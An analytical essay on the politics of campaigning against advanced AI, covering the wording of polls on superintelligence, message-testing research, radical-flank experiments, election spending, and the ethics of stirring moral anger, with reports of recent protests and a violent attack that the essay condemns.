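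In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signatories ranged from the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist.

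This strategy relies on many people acting to prevent a danger to everybody. By Olson's argument, supporters with an instrumental motive may leave the marching to others. Tomas the organist would march anyway, but a pause on new models would not stop today's models from writing hymns and condolence letters.

On November 21 about 1,000 people marched through London for a pause on AI, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. If PauseAI's "tens of thousands" of new supporters number at least 20,000, no more than one in twenty marched, though many presumably live far from London. The nuclear freeze movement shrank as fear of war eased, and this movement could shrink too if the September news fades.

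The essay *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* argued that small protests can win a lot of press coverage, and that AI protesters mainly lacked political allies. It left open whether a dramatic event would shift opinion, as had happened with GM food in Europe. Protesters have since gained some allies, and perhaps such an event. The campaign group Irreplaceable's web page *National Walkout to Freeze AI* cites a September 2026 bill from Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

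People who hear the case about extinction at length can find it persuasive. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. But the audience had chosen to come and was already worried, and Nate Soares, who co-wrote the study, had also co-written the book that the event was about.

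### What the polls on superintelligence asked

Campaigners often cite polls in which most people oppose superintelligence. The wording of the questions varies a great deal.

| Who asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, September 2026 | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed |
| Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban, fall 2025 | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe, or never |
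| Quinnipiac, a university pollster, September 2026 | How fast should companies develop powerful AI? | 30% said stop until someone can evaluate its safety; 47% said slow down |
| An organization that Alex Bores founded, September 2026 | Is AI moving too fast? | About half said yes |

The Future of Life Institute's question was easy to agree with, because few people would say that companies should develop something before it is safe. Bryson Gillette's question mentioned companies, so some people could have answered out of distrust of them. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that Bryson Gillette defined superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. A definition that mentioned curing diseases might have drawn less opposition.

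In the same survey of 1,000 registered voters, 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over such a system. Even with the smallest possible overlap between this group and those who opposed superintelligence, 19% of the sample must have held both views. That is a third of the opponents, and the true share is probably higher. So at least some opponents also hold a belief about the consequences of superintelligence, though that belief may not cause their opposition.

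Polls done for advocates don't always produce the most alarming figures. Half of the voters in the poll for Bores's organization thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll a couple of weeks later. Gold also reports that voters of both parties in the Bores poll wanted the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. Siding with billionaires is an unattractive answer, so that result is little guide to what rules people would accept.

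### Joining other people's fights

Some campaigners want to start with issues that already anger people and lead them from there to extinction risk. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published by the news site Transformer, quotes John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, as saying that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". In Sherman's example, a father in Ohio worries about AI at work while a data center goes up behind the local school and his teenager talks to ChatGPT. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever organizes will shape the law.

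In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages might work. They work for Seismic Foundation, which commissions research on public concern about AI; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four random messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

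This method ranks messages but doesn't measure how persuasive each one is. Someone who finds a message about jobs very convincing and one about extinction fairly convincing may pick extinction as the weakest of the four, just as they would if it didn't convince them at all. Participants also didn't have to sign or send anything. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the message that scored best could still lead to little action.

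Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own experience. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this explanation on AI. The rush to join PauseAI eleven months later suggests that who gives the warning and what is in the news at the time may matter as much as the theme.

Others have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short summaries about AI catastrophes, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits. A control group read none.

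Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. In the next, larger experiment, there was a small change in the other direction that could easily be chance. People rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

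This is good evidence about what a few headlines do to readers' beliefs. But critics of extinction talk worry mostly about what newspapers cover, what foundations fund and what legislators have time for. An essay on the results, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, argues that people should generally assume that claims that one worry about AI distracts from another are false. That seems too strong for a legislature, which can pass only a limited number of bills in a session.

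Campaigners can also keep the same subject but appeal to their audience's values, which the sociologist Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg call moral reframing. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), they had liberals write arguments to persuade conservatives to accept same-sex marriage. Only 9% appealed to values more typical of conservatives, such as loyalty, while 69% appealed to liberal ones. Conservatives did much the same when persuading liberals on another issue. In further experiments, conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans.

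For AI, reframing might mean talking to conservatives about parents' authority and to liberals about fairness. Appealing to patriotism is riskier, because a voter who thinks of AI as a dangerous weapon may want the United States to get it first. Reframing would also do little to persuade Priya, the illustrator, who is waiting to see what other illustrators think.

### Will the anger reach the rules that matter?

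Trippenbach and colleagues expect anger about everyday harms to produce laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide, a legislature might require companies to test models before release. But they warn that the legislature might settle for age limits or a symbolic ban. The first row of the table uses their examples, and the other two rows are invented.

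| Grievance | A law that might satisfy people without making advanced models safer | A law that might do both |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots harm children | Age limits for chatbots | Testing before release, and liability for harm |
| A data center is coming | A town's ban on the building | State permits only for developers that accept outside audits |
| AI takes jobs | Notice before layoffs | Public reports on what each new model can do before it goes on sale |

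If the anger is expressive, either a law against data centers or a law on auditing advanced models may satisfy people, provided it sounds like a defeat for the companies. The easier one to pass will usually win. Voters may block dozens of data centers while an auditing bill sits in committee, as the FRONTIER Act did in November.

Instrumental motives can also be a problem for campaigners. Ruth wants to keep her power bill down, and a data center would raise it just as much if its owner accepted audits. Parents gain more from the law in the right-hand column, because testing a chatbot before release could protect their children. So concern about child safety is more likely than concern about data centers to lead to support for testing, at least among people who judge a law by its results.

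So far, anger at buildings does not seem to have reduced demand for regulation. In the Annenberg surveys, both rose between the spring and summer of 2026, but that was before most of the local votes. Researchers could now compare towns that won a ban in November with similar towns that never voted, to see whether people in the towns with bans have lost interest in AI policy.

A wide alliance can also tie an issue to one party. Irreplaceable's partners for a national walkout on October 20 included Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race. Its appeal combined extinction warnings from AI researchers with complaints about jobs, climate and surveillance. Most of the partners lean left, so a Republican who shares the fear of extinction might feel out of place.

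In London, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. Its complaints included misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, but it did not mention extinction or tests of advanced models. Hundreds of people marched on December 5 (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). Letting people march with a group they already belong to is a good way to use identity motives, but each bloc also brings its own priorities.

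*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* distinguishes between politics that safety campaigners can't avoid, such as licensing and treaties, and "hobby politics", such as their views on immigration or the Middle East, which loses them credibility with people who disagree. A ban on data centers doesn't fit neatly into either group. It could slow AI development, but many of the people voting for it just want less noise.

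### Election money and quiet persuasion

Campaigners who spend money on elections assume that voters will punish candidates for siding with the AI industry. Wimbish (2026), in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*, reports that Guardrails Alliance had raised $5 million by June. The group couldn't match the industry's spending, so it set out to tell people who already hated AI where the industry's money was going. That might be enough for voters with an identity motive, who mainly need to know which candidate is on their side.

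If these voters care more about inflation, the money achieves little. Losing can also send the wrong message. In June Bores wrote in The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026) that his race would be a lesson to every other politician. He lost, so politicians may have learned to avoid AI safety, although the winner had also campaigned on it. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in September Bores was trying to get Democrats to agree on AI. That could make AI more salient within the party but make it harder for Republicans to support the same rules.

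The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that the field should not organize the public at all, because a movement would endanger campaigners' two assets, expert credibility and public support that nobody had manufactured. He expects opponents to blame expert groups for whatever protesters do wrong.

Leicht also objects that the right policies keep changing as the technology does. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, its demand would have been unworkable two years later. Road safety campaigners can count deaths to decide whether to move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure whether the risk of extinction has fallen. So he expects supporters to treat a change of demands as a betrayal and to drift toward more popular causes.

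Leicht also thinks legislators would discount calls and letters if they could trace them to a few wealthy donors. He believes that the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws because its opponents looked like ordinary citizens. Critics have since made the accusation he predicted, including in Eastman's (2026) headline about protests in September, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. The accusation doesn't seem to have done much damage to public support yet, since two thirds of Americans still wanted more regulation in October. But polls of the public don't show whether legislators now give less weight to the calls and letters they receive, which was Leicht's concern.

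Work on AI safety has produced results without public pressure. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's 2023 order on AI, safety requirements in the European Union's AI Act, and Britain's AI Security Institute. Some of these results were fragile, and Trump revoked Biden's order. When officials adopt a policy without public pressure, other officials can reverse it without facing public protest.

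Quiet persuasion works best if the public's support is instrumental and lasts until a legislator needs it. If the support is expressive, it will probably go to whoever offers people a way to show it, who may have no interest in testing models. Leicht instead proposes narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as artists, workers or the young. He cites Encode, which has combined youth activism with laws against sexual images of children. Such groups can use an existing identity, and a mistake by one does less harm to the rest.

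### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Some activists hope that radical groups make moderate ones look reasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested this with 2,772 people. Participants read about one campaign group, whose tactics and aims the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same. In the animal rights experiment, the radical version of the first group blocked traffic and doused streets with blood and entrails. In the climate experiment, it damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones at employees' cars.

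Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group in both experiments, by about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers typically differ). In the climate experiment, average support rose from 69 to 73, and willingness to act for the moderate group rose from 49 to 53. But the radical group lost support, and in the animal rights experiment its loss was about four times as large as the moderate group's gain.

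Radical aims did not increase support for the moderate group. People who read about a group that wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year supported the moderate group no more than people who read about one that wanted to phase out fossil fuels in homes and cars over 15 years. PauseAI has an ambitious aim but bans its members from illegal activity, so the experiments give little reason to think that a call for a pause makes independent audits look modest.

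The design also favored the moderates, as Simpson and colleagues point out. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made the contrast easy to see. Weeks later, they might have remembered only that animal rights activists throw blood. Outside the experiment, opponents would also try to link the groups, and Leicht doubts that the public could tell safety organizations apart when they share donors.

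There seem to be no experiments on protests about AI. The closest evidence is again about climate. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments in which extreme protests reduced support for the protesters, but in one of them people became more concerned about climate change and more willing to act. Transformer also describes Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. Although the public disliked the tactic, moderate groups working on insulation then made progress, which they might have done anyway.

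On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack, but its rules could not stop people from connecting the group to it. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, moderates benefited because participants saw them as different from the radicals, and an opponent of PauseAI could now easily blur that difference.

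### Is it right to encourage moral anger?

One objection to using moral anger is that it makes people refuse compromises. The best evidence comes from research on technologies close to AI. In *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* (2022), Rabia Kodapanakkal and three colleagues showed about 4,700 Americans arguments against crime surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral arguments persuaded people, but also made them less willing to compromise and more likely to see the issue in moral terms. Practical arguments also persuaded people, and made them less likely to see the issue in moral terms. So a campaigner who wants a negotiated law often doesn't need anger.

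Another objection is that anger makes mistakes hard to correct. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, told Transformer that an alliance with wider opposition to AI would be overwhelmed by passionate people who understand the subject badly, and gave the water use of data centers as an example. A movement that has told its members for a year that chatbots are draining rivers will find it awkward to publish a lower estimate of their water use.

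Defenders of moral anger reply that movements have often needed it. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, points to the campaign against the slave trade, which began in earnest in 1787 and won a ban in 1807. Slavery was deeply embedded in the economy and very costly to abolish. Few of the hundreds of thousands of people who signed petitions against the trade had anything to gain, so a campaign that relied on self-interest would have failed.

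That campaign also compromised. Moral anger kept the issue alive, and people who were willing to bargain wrote the laws. In 1806 the campaign's allies in Parliament won a law against supplying slaves to foreign colonies, which they presented largely as a wartime measure against Britain's enemies. It stopped much of the trade before the campaign had fully won the moral argument. In 1833 Parliament voted to free most slaves in the British Empire and to pay their owners £20 million, which many abolitionists found repugnant.

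History also has many angry movements that failed or were wrong. American campaigners against alcohol won a constitutional ban in 1919, which lasted until its repeal in 1933. Looking only at successful movements would make moral anger seem more useful than it is. Even so, companies that want no rules already have lobbyists, while people who each have only a small stake need some reason to take part, which anger can provide.

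How a campaign words its demand may matter more than how angry it is. The Statement on Superintelligence says what would lift the ban, so a supporter who saw good evidence of safety could support lifting it without contradicting their earlier position. A slogan against AI in general doesn't include such a condition. Conditions won't persuade people like Tomas to accept the technology, but they let everyone else treat new evidence as a reason to negotiate.

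The anger can still get out of hand. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would want to shut the work down. Transformer argues that organized politics gives angry people a better outlet, and that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. This is somewhat reassuring, but a single attacker can do great harm, and nobody knows whether a larger movement would have calmed the man arrested in April or encouraged him.

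Taking "side roads" also raises a question of honesty. A campaigner who fears extinction can sincerely help parents who fear for their children, since one person may care about both. But a parent who volunteered for a child safety bill would have good reason to feel used if they later learned that the organizers had traded away its protections for children to get tests for bioweapons. Campaigners can avoid this by telling allies what they want from the start, and by backing only bills they could justify in terms of those allies' own concerns.
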